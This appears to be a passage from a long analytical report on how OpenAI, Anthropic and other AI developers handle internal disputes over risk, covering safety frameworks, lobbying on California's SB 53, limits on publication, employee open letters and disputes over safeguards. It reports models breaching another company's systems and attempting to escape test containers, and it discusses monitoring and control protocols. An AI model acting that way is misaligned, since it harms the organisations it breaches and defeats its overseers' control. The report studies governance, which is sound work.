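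The rules for changing the two OpenAI documents also make it hard to assign the documents to opposing departments. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different functions, reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework. It can also propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, as can the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. Government affairs is not named on that list, although its chief may count as executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process for the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates are necessary.

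Neither document records who argued for or against including any risk. Two employees who agreed on every probability could have written the two lists, one working from the statutes and the other from the five criteria. Drafts or meeting minutes might show a dispute between departments, but OpenAI has not published any.

The two-document arrangement creates a practical problem. Harms below the Preparedness Framework's bar and outside the law's four categories, such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mental health, are left to other company rules. OpenAI studies emotional well-being and prohibits many harmful uses, but the Safety Advisory Group doesn't apply its threshold procedure to these harms unless someone brings them to it.

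### The unfinished rewrite

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to connect monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. The Free Press Journal described this as a rewrite of a document that largely dates from 2023 in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

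OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, the company rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before training runs. The nine items dated from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework. The old ratings also remained in use. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that OpenAI had given a second model the Critical label.

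In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The 2025 version has no finished safeguards for that level and commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has specified them. When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI therefore had to explain its safeguards in separate announcements.

Those announcements give some idea of how OpenAI's threat assumptions have changed. The 2025 framework ties most safeguards for High models to release, with some exceptions for internal use. In August 2026 OpenAI emphasised the growing danger of developing and testing models inside the company. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as a model called Sol use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.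 An adviser like Peter, who expected problems to start inside the company, would have wanted similar monitoring before July.

OpenAI's later public account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, keeps the same emphasis. It arranges safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. A new framework might use the same structure and give the stage of a model's life as much weight as the list of risks.

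### A disagreement inside OpenAI

To see how OpenAI's procedure handles a dispute, suppose Ruth and Peter work there. They still disagree over the trial with novices and the model's two attempts to open files outside its test environment. Ruth wants to delay the release because she fears misuse, while Peter wants to limit internal use because he fears misalignment.

The first step supports Ruth's view, because OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a 2021 baseline, which is close to her comparison with a search engine. Peter's comparison with the older AI model becomes relevant later, when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient and considers the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI can use both baselines without deciding which adviser is right, because each applies to a different question.

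The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The company must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would release nothing above "medium" risk, and reported that the 2025 changes split safety and security experts. Peter's argument about baselines is part of this existing public dispute over how far a company should relax its safeguards when others already have.

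Next, staff write a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, with test scores and any observations that affect how to interpret them. Peter needs the report to include the two file episodes, but Ruth might object that they reflect a badly built test. OpenAI's framework gives Peter some support, because it lists a model's attempt to escape a container (the closed environment it runs in) as evidence against its alignment.

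The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive can include laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model, so the group could order Ruth's larger trial. If it finds that the model is High in biology, OpenAI must protect the weights against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release.

Peter may have the best chance of getting his concern considered if Ruth wins. A High rating in biology alone does not require safeguards against misalignment before internal use, though a High rating in cybersecurity does if that use is large-scale. But one of OpenAI's planned responses to long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any tracked area. If this model has that ability, a finding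 that it can help novices make weapons could therefore also bring Peter's concern before the group. If the model is below every High threshold, the procedure gives the group much less reason to consider his concern.

The Safety Advisory Group then has to settle its position. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If four members agreed with Ruth and three with Peter, the chair could send leadership a single recommendation. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning. The framework doesn't require that record to include the minority's view, though a careful chair might include it.

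The framework also directs the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This clearly helps, because needless delay makes safety advice easier to dismiss. It could also put more of the burden on Ruth, whose plan delays a release, than on an adviser who only wants better filters.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Either can also act without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. A board committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Ruth and Peter can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

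The people who supply OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group with evidence have changed since 2023. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave a dedicated Preparedness team the technical work, including regular reports to the group. The 2025 version has the group work in partnership with the leader of the safety organisation. Constantin relays a report that OpenAI later disbanded the Preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes it. The May 2026 document still names a head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes.

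OpenAI's legal framework requires the company to document why it accepts a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This could help a dissenter. Peter could ask the company to state in that document that the case for release depends on the file episodes being test errors. If similar episodes happened after release, the company would then have a written reason to reopen its decision.

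### Feedback at Anthropic and outside assessors

Anthropic specifies more explicitly who receives internal criticism. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which started a separate dispute. Under the new policy, the company assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports. Internal feedback on a report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint members of its board.

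Peter could use this route to get his objection past the executives who might disagree with him. Anthropic must also share its reports with at least 200 staff, so he could find the weak point in an argument without sitting on a small committee. However, a wide readership doesn't guarantee frank comments. Peter may hesitate to criticise a report in front of the colleagues who wrote it, or assume that another reader will.

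Other developers are less specific about who makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves it to an appropriate corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Meta's 2025 framework gave the decision to a leadership team. Neither framework explains how an employee's objection would reach the people who decide.

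The table compares Anthropic's procedure with OpenAI's procedures for releasing a model and for changing the list of risks in its legal document.

| Question | OpenAI: releasing a model | OpenAI: changing the Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic: Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Staff write reports; the Safety Advisory Group writes a recommendation | Safety, security, compliance, legal or executive leaders propose; the legal department oversees | Anthropic staff |
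| Is dissent on record? | Decision and reasoning are; no rule covers minority views | Public changelog gives reasons for material changes; no rule covers minority views | Internal feedback accompanies the report |
| Who sees it? | Leadership and the board's safety committee; staff can request a summary | The board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland see material changes | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust; at least 200 staff see the report |
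| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designated person | Legal department determines which updates are necessary | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can reverse? | Board | Both boards have oversight of material changes | Board and Trust must approve some decisions |

Outside reviewers can give dissenting staff another audience. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of Risk Reports, and the company has pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that pledge. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

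Apollo's terms show how much of an internal disagreement could reach the public. Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, testing claims about, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined.

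Under those terms, Peter could explain his worry to an assessor, who could then look for evidence in the logs. The assessor could not simply publish that some staff disagreed with the official view. That restriction protects against rumours, but because of it, readers of the published reports may learn little about how divided the advice was.

### Reporting a breach and disputing an assumption

Companies have clearer procedures for employees who think someone has broken the rules than for employees who think the rules are based on a mistake. If OpenAI released a model without writing the Capabilities Report its framework requires, an employee could report that through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI commits to investigate and to correct any breach it substantiates. But if the Capabilities Report followed every rule and an employee thought it left out the most likely route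 to disaster, an investigator could find full compliance without addressing the employee's objection.

OpenAI lets staff raise concerns about the framework's "implementation" as well as about violations, which might cover some of Peter's case. But if he thinks the five criteria exclude a serious risk, he would need to propose a change to the framework itself. The proposal would go to the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation and then to the leadership, the same people who oversee the existing version.

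SB 53 also has stronger provisions for reporting violations and dangers than for internal debate about risks. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. It also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

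The California law's provision on dangers gives Peter some protection even if nobody has broken a rule. He would need reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, and a difference of opinion about baselines might not be enough. The provision covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technical evaluator would normally qualify, but a government affairs employee with the same fear probably would not. If policy and technical staff disagreed about risk, the law would therefore protect warnings from technical staff better than those from policy staff.

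The European Code of Practice comes closer to protecting ordinary disagreement. Its signatories commit to assigning clear responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently assuring that it is adequate. They also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include open challenge to decisions about risk, enough independence for risk staff to assess risks without bias, and anonymous surveys about whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. Signatories can also demonstrate such a culture by telling workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who take well-founded information to the authorities.

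A signatory can choose among these examples, so the Code does not oblige OpenAI to put Peter's minority view before the board. The legal framework that OpenAI published to meet the Code describes risk management and compliance reviews in general terms and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. A regulator who wanted to know whether staff can challenge a decision in practice would have to look at the surveys or interview employees.

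### Whether safety advisers should have a veto

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or act without it, so an obvious reform would be to let the group block a release. The strongest reason is that wrongly releasing a model could do more harm than wrongly delaying one. A company can usually recover from a few months' delay, whereas OpenAI selects its tracked risks partly because their harms are immediate or impossible to repair. The company also collects the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe. A chief executive who weighs only the company's interests will therefore take too much risk, and an adviser with a veto could prevent that.

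But a veto would also affect whom the chief executive appoints. At a company that considers ten releases a year, a cautious adviser might object to four. If she can only advise, and the chief executive finds two of her objections convincing, her advice stops two releases. With a veto, she would stop all four. The chief executive, who considers two of those vetoes mistakes, might replace her with someone who would object to only one release. The veto would then stop one release a year, fewer than advice alone did.

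That outcome isn't certain, because an executive who values the company's reputation for safety might keep the cautious adviser, and staff or the public might notice the replacement. But OpenAI's current arrangements would make replacing an adviser easy, since leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time and picks the chair. For a veto to be serious, members would need longer terms, and a body other than management would have to appoint them, such as the board or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's board can already reverse decisions, which is something like a veto, but it depends heavily on leadership for information about which ones to reverse.

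The company would also have to choose which decisions the veto covers. Ruth could use a veto over releases to get her larger trial, while Peter would want the power to stop training or internal use. If the company gave them both what they wanted, people preparing for different disasters could block it at every stage.

OpenAI has created a narrower power to stop work, which avoids some of these problems. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August 2026, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade the chief executive first. The rule applies only to alarms about what a model is doing at that moment, so neither Ruth nor Peter could use it to stop a release if they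 thought the company had chosen the wrong baseline.

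## Disputes over legislation, publication and public positions

Disputes over laws, research papers and open letters leave more public evidence than arguments inside an advisory group, because at least one side usually wants an audience. Most of the documented disputes involve OpenAI, and in these a person's department was a poor predictor of their position. Staff and former staff mainly disagreed about who should regulate AI, how the company should treat its critics and what employees may publish. They rarely argued in public about which danger was most likely.

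### OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the European Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name the bill. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to having the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models, so it could have expected to qualify on either ground.

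Lehane argued that federal and European bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a similar warning about a "patchwork" of state laws. The argument about China rests on its own threat assumption, that the harm to avoid is an authoritarian country taking the lead in AI. Lehane gave no view on how likely an American model was to cause a catastrophe. He may have thought the risk was small, or that the federal government would handle it better than California.

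Nathan Calvin opposed the proposal. He is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that worked on the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported his argument that Lehane's exemption could have freed OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main safety and transparency requirements. How much California would have lost depends on how much the European Code and the federal agreements require in practice, and Calvin and Lehane evidently disagreed about that.

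OpenAI's safety staff had meanwhile been publishing warnings, and the company had updated its Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks, four months before Lehane's letter. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the company's work on monitoring models' reasoning and on safety reports, but condemned what she called dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

In October 2025 TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* relayed a claim from one unnamed person outside OpenAI that a split was developing between the company's government affairs team and its research organisation. The contrast between the research and the lobbying is easy to document, but it could exist without an internal argument, because researchers write about dangers, lobbyists negotiate over bills, and each group might know little about the other's work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI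 safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew how it was treating the bill's supporters. If he was right, most of its researchers are unlikely to have been fighting the lobbyists over that treatment.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). Lehane said afterwards that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill and that the final version offered a clearer path to matching federal standards. Calvin said he laughed out loud when he read this.

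### The subpoenas and Achiam's objection

Adler was referring to a set of subpoenas. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit. Encode had filed an amicus brief (a submission from a group that is not a party to the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a demand for documents.

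The text of the demand is public because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, released it in his own defence. Mowshowitz reprinted all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Several concern possible links to Musk or to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others are much broader and cover the sources of Encode's funding and all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

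Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine, that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating the campaigns against it, and that lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, replied that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief, and that three of the other groups had not filed one. Encode refused to hand over any documents. The wording of the requests supports Calvin's complaint that they went well beyond Musk, but it can't establish whether OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone or failed to restrain their lawyers.

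Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Lehane's letter fits that description if harmonization includes letting a company meet the state's requirements by signing a different agreement.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, voiced the clearest dissent from inside the company on the day Calvin told his story. He wrote that he might be risking his whole career and that the subpoenas did not "seem great". He urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

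Achiam, a safety specialist, objected to how OpenAI used its power, not to the lobbyists' view of AI risk. He called his opinions on SB 53 "entirely orthogonal" to his complaint and declined to give them, beyond saying that he valued protections for whistleblowers. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI, and he wanted the company to take part in debates over safety bills.

Kwon kept defending the subpoenas. OpenAI dissolved Achiam's team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist, and in July he announced he was leaving. He gave colleagues no single reason, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), citing WIRED. Nothing on record connects his departure to what he wrote about the subpoenas.

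Former technical and policy staff also took the same side in an earlier dispute over a California bill, SB 1047. In August 2024, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a public letter attacking OpenAI's opposition to the bill, Saunders signing as a former member of the company's technical staff and Kokotajlo as a former member of its policy staff (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They preferred the approach of Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the bill probably beneficial. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

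Kokotajlo explained his disappointment to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. As he remembered it, the plan in 2022 had been to test for long-term dangers, get companies to promise how they would respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then use those promises as a template for law. OpenAI had made such promises and then opposed SB 1047, which would have made some of them compulsory. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's fears could still have preferred voluntary rules, for example because companies can revise them faster than a legislature can. Kwon later defended the company by pointing out that, during the SB 1047 debate, it had told employees they were free to sign a petition supporting the bill.

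### From seeking an exemption to seeking stricter rules

In August 2026, a year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted a LinkedIn post in which the company's global affairs team praised the law as an important foundation. The team wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

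The obvious explanation for OpenAI's request is the breach of Hugging Face in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presented the request as a response to the breach and to similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The proposed definition fits this explanation because it closely describes what OpenAI's models had done.

But OpenAI had become more favourable to state laws before it disclosed the breach. On 15 July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with moving the country towards a common baseline, a process he called "reverse federalism". Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* describes the strategy as encouraging large states to adopt similar rules that serve as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. Lehane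 had also wanted a single set of rules in 2025, and once the large states' laws resembled one another, he could support them without giving up that aim.

The dates therefore suggest that OpenAI accepted SB 53 in large part for strategic reasons, and that the breach led to the specific request for monitoring. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published an account of how it decided.

OpenAI's positions on bills other than SB 53 suggest a further shift over the summer. In July it endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic supported. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply, while OpenAI's did neither. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including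 one that Nair (2026) described as mandating independent assessments of AI risk. Nair's own interpretation was that the Hugging Face breach had clearly sped up the change.

Commercial interest, as well as fear of its own models, could have led OpenAI to make the same request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that the new duties would weigh most heavily on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had already set up its own monitoring and complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would place a similar burden on its rivals.

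The proposal came from global affairs, the department that Lehane led when he wrote the 2025 letter. The people who investigated the breach may well have persuaded him or his team, but no document or named person describes such a conversation. The reversal shows that a policy department can change its position a great deal within a year, though it's weak evidence that technical staff persuaded the department to do so.

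### What staff may publish

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, had complaints that went beyond legislation. That August he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the dangers of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He estimated that about 14 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff had left that year. He thought OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for what would follow.

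An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risk crucial. The spokesperson did not address the claim about publication. Kokotajlo spoke under his own name and had been in a position to know, but did not identify any paper the company had blocked or altered, so outsiders can't check how large the effect was.

Miles Brundage gave a milder account two months later. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI and the wider world on preparing for AGI. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Brundage said publicly that he left because OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, and because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. He believed that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and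 said OpenAI's leadership would not find this controversial.

Brundage and the executives apparently agreed, at least in broad terms, that OpenAI was unprepared, but they disagreed about what he should be able to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its staff elsewhere. The company also wished him well and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

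The third to leave was Tom Cunningham, who researched AI's economic effects and left in September 2025. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited anonymous sources who said his farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that at least one other member of the team had also left in recent months.

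Kwon's reply is better documented, because WIRED obtained a copy. He told staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. The principle sounds reasonable for a company that is releasing the technology. It could also delay the publication of awkward findings, since a researcher may discover that AI is putting people out of work long before anyone has a remedy.

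All three men did policy work by most definitions. Kokotajlo studied governance, Brundage advised on preparedness and Cunningham studied the economy. They were in conflict with people who also worked on policy or who spoke for the company, so a survey comparing OpenAI's policy staff with its engineers would count both sides of this dispute as policy staff.

Limits on publication reduce the chance that an outsider will find a mistake in the company's assumptions, even if researchers can still warn executives in private. They can also distort the published evidence. Suppose a team writes ten papers, of which five find serious harm and five find little. If the company releases all five reassuring papers and only two of the others, five of the seven published papers will be reassuring, although the team's findings were evenly split. This would mislead a legislator or a new employee catching up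 on the subject, though not an executive who had read all ten.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that the signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down.

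The signatories Mowshowitz lists in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* come from both sides of the supposed divide between policy and technical staff. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball. Anthropic's included the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Dario Amodei, and Jack Clark, who had run the policy division. Google DeepMind's included its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, and its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

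Andrew Trask counted the signatures soon after publication and compared them with the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's. Shared beliefs may explain some of the difference, and so may the fact that Anthropic's chief executive had signed. The count doesn't separate departments, so it doesn't show whether engineers were more likely to sign than policy staff. Employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may not have heard of it in time. Willison (2026) noted that the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

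Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems that help build their successors pointed to the same need. OpenAI said the world might someday have to pace AI development, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. The next day, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

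The signatories made the same request, but their comments show that they held very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that humanity could survive only through a coordinated slowdown. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, did not favour stopping and hoped for a future with many superintelligent systems. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried about both misuse and misalignment.

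Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought the wording hid these differences. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-ins, while many signatories meant the destruction of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it, arguing that more explicit wording would have drawn fewer signatures.

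Ruth and Peter could both have signed. Ruth might want the option to slow down in case a model makes biological weapons easy to build, and Peter in case models start to escape their developers' control. They would disagree again as soon as somebody had to decide which test result should trigger the slowdown and which work should stop. People who agree on how to prepare may therefore still disagree about what the danger is, and a chief executive who saw only the signatures would miss that.

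The federal government was unlikely to welcome the request, since by late September President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". That month OpenAI said that AI systems do not yet improve themselves without human involvement, and that nobody should pursue such self-improvement until it can be done safely.

### The opposite complaint

The stereotype is that technical staff worry about human extinction and policy staff think it too remote to plan for. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, comes closest to the policy stereotype. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), she said the companies were once again discussing existential risk while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her main example was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people. According to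 the article, the new warnings also drew attention away from subjects such as mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres.

Shoker's complaint is partly about values and partly about timing, like that of the critics who want Anthropic to put present-day harms first. Her example is also hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. A model that helps an army select targets may do what its developer and customer intended, so neither Ruth's identity checks nor Peter's live monitoring would prevent the harm. The developer would have to refuse the customer or restrict the contract, a decision that usually involves lawyers and executives more than model evaluators.

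Her claim that one subject displaces the other is plausible, since legislators and journalists have limited time, but it is harder to establish. Employees have campaigned on both. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of workers at the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. That many signatures are unlikely to have come from policy staff alone.

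In response to the Associated Press's wider suggestion that their warnings were self-serving, Anthropic pointed to its years of support for regulation and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. Neither company addressed military uses in the replies the article reported.

Kokotajlo, interviewed for the same article, feared almost the opposite: that the companies' talk was weakening the political will to prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or the creation of biological weapons. He and Shoker both left policy jobs at OpenAI and distrust its public warnings. Shoker thinks the warnings distract from harms that AI is already doing, while Kokotajlo thinks they make people less likely to act on the far larger harms he expects.

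## Disputes over releases, training and safeguards

Throughout 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic faced arguments over which models to release, when to stop training and which safeguards to require. Some were between a company and outside critics, and others were between employees and executives. Nobody seems to have reported one between policy and technical staff. But outsiders mostly learned of the disputes through accusations, leaks and dismissals, so a quieter disagreement between two departments could easily have stayed private.

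| Dispute | Competing assumptions | Known sides | Decision | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The model could not work alone for long, or nobody could be sure of that | OpenAI and outside critics | OpenAI ruled the disputed safeguards unnecessary | Public statements from both sides |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Pausing alone would achieve little, or the pledge was worth keeping anyway | Anthropic and outside critics | Anthropic removed the pledge | One author's public account and critics' replies |
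| Monitoring before the Hugging Face breach | Tests could go ahead as they were, or they needed closer monitoring | Executives and two employees | Testing went ahead | Emails that reporters saw |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Risk assessment works best beside model development, or in one central team | Executives, critics and some unnamed staff | OpenAI divided the work | Unnamed sources and a partial denial |
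| Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | Safeguards could contain the models, or could not yet | Unknown | OpenAI paused work, released Astra with limits and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Company announcements and press reports |
| Unreleased models in November | People can learn to control them in time, or cannot | Employees with differing views, some of whom distrust executives | Anthropic delayed one training run | More than two dozen unnamed sources |

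### What counted as autonomy

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards.

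The critics read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating. In the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work alone for long periods. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so didn't need the safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was among the internal experts who judged that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. They relied partly on proxy tests, which measure something close to that ability. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

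People who start with different assumptions can still disagree after a clean result on a proxy test. Suppose the tests detect three-quarters of autonomous models and never raise a false alarm. An adviser who initially put the chance that the model was autonomous at 40% should lower it to about 14% after a clean result (0.10 ÷ 0.70). An adviser who started at 10% should end up just below 3%. The first might reasonably still want safeguards that the second could consider a waste of effort.

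Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was unambiguous and that OpenAI had failed to follow its plan or to update it before the release. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because California's SB 53 requires little more of a company than to choose its own safety plan, follow it and describe it honestly. OpenAI was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

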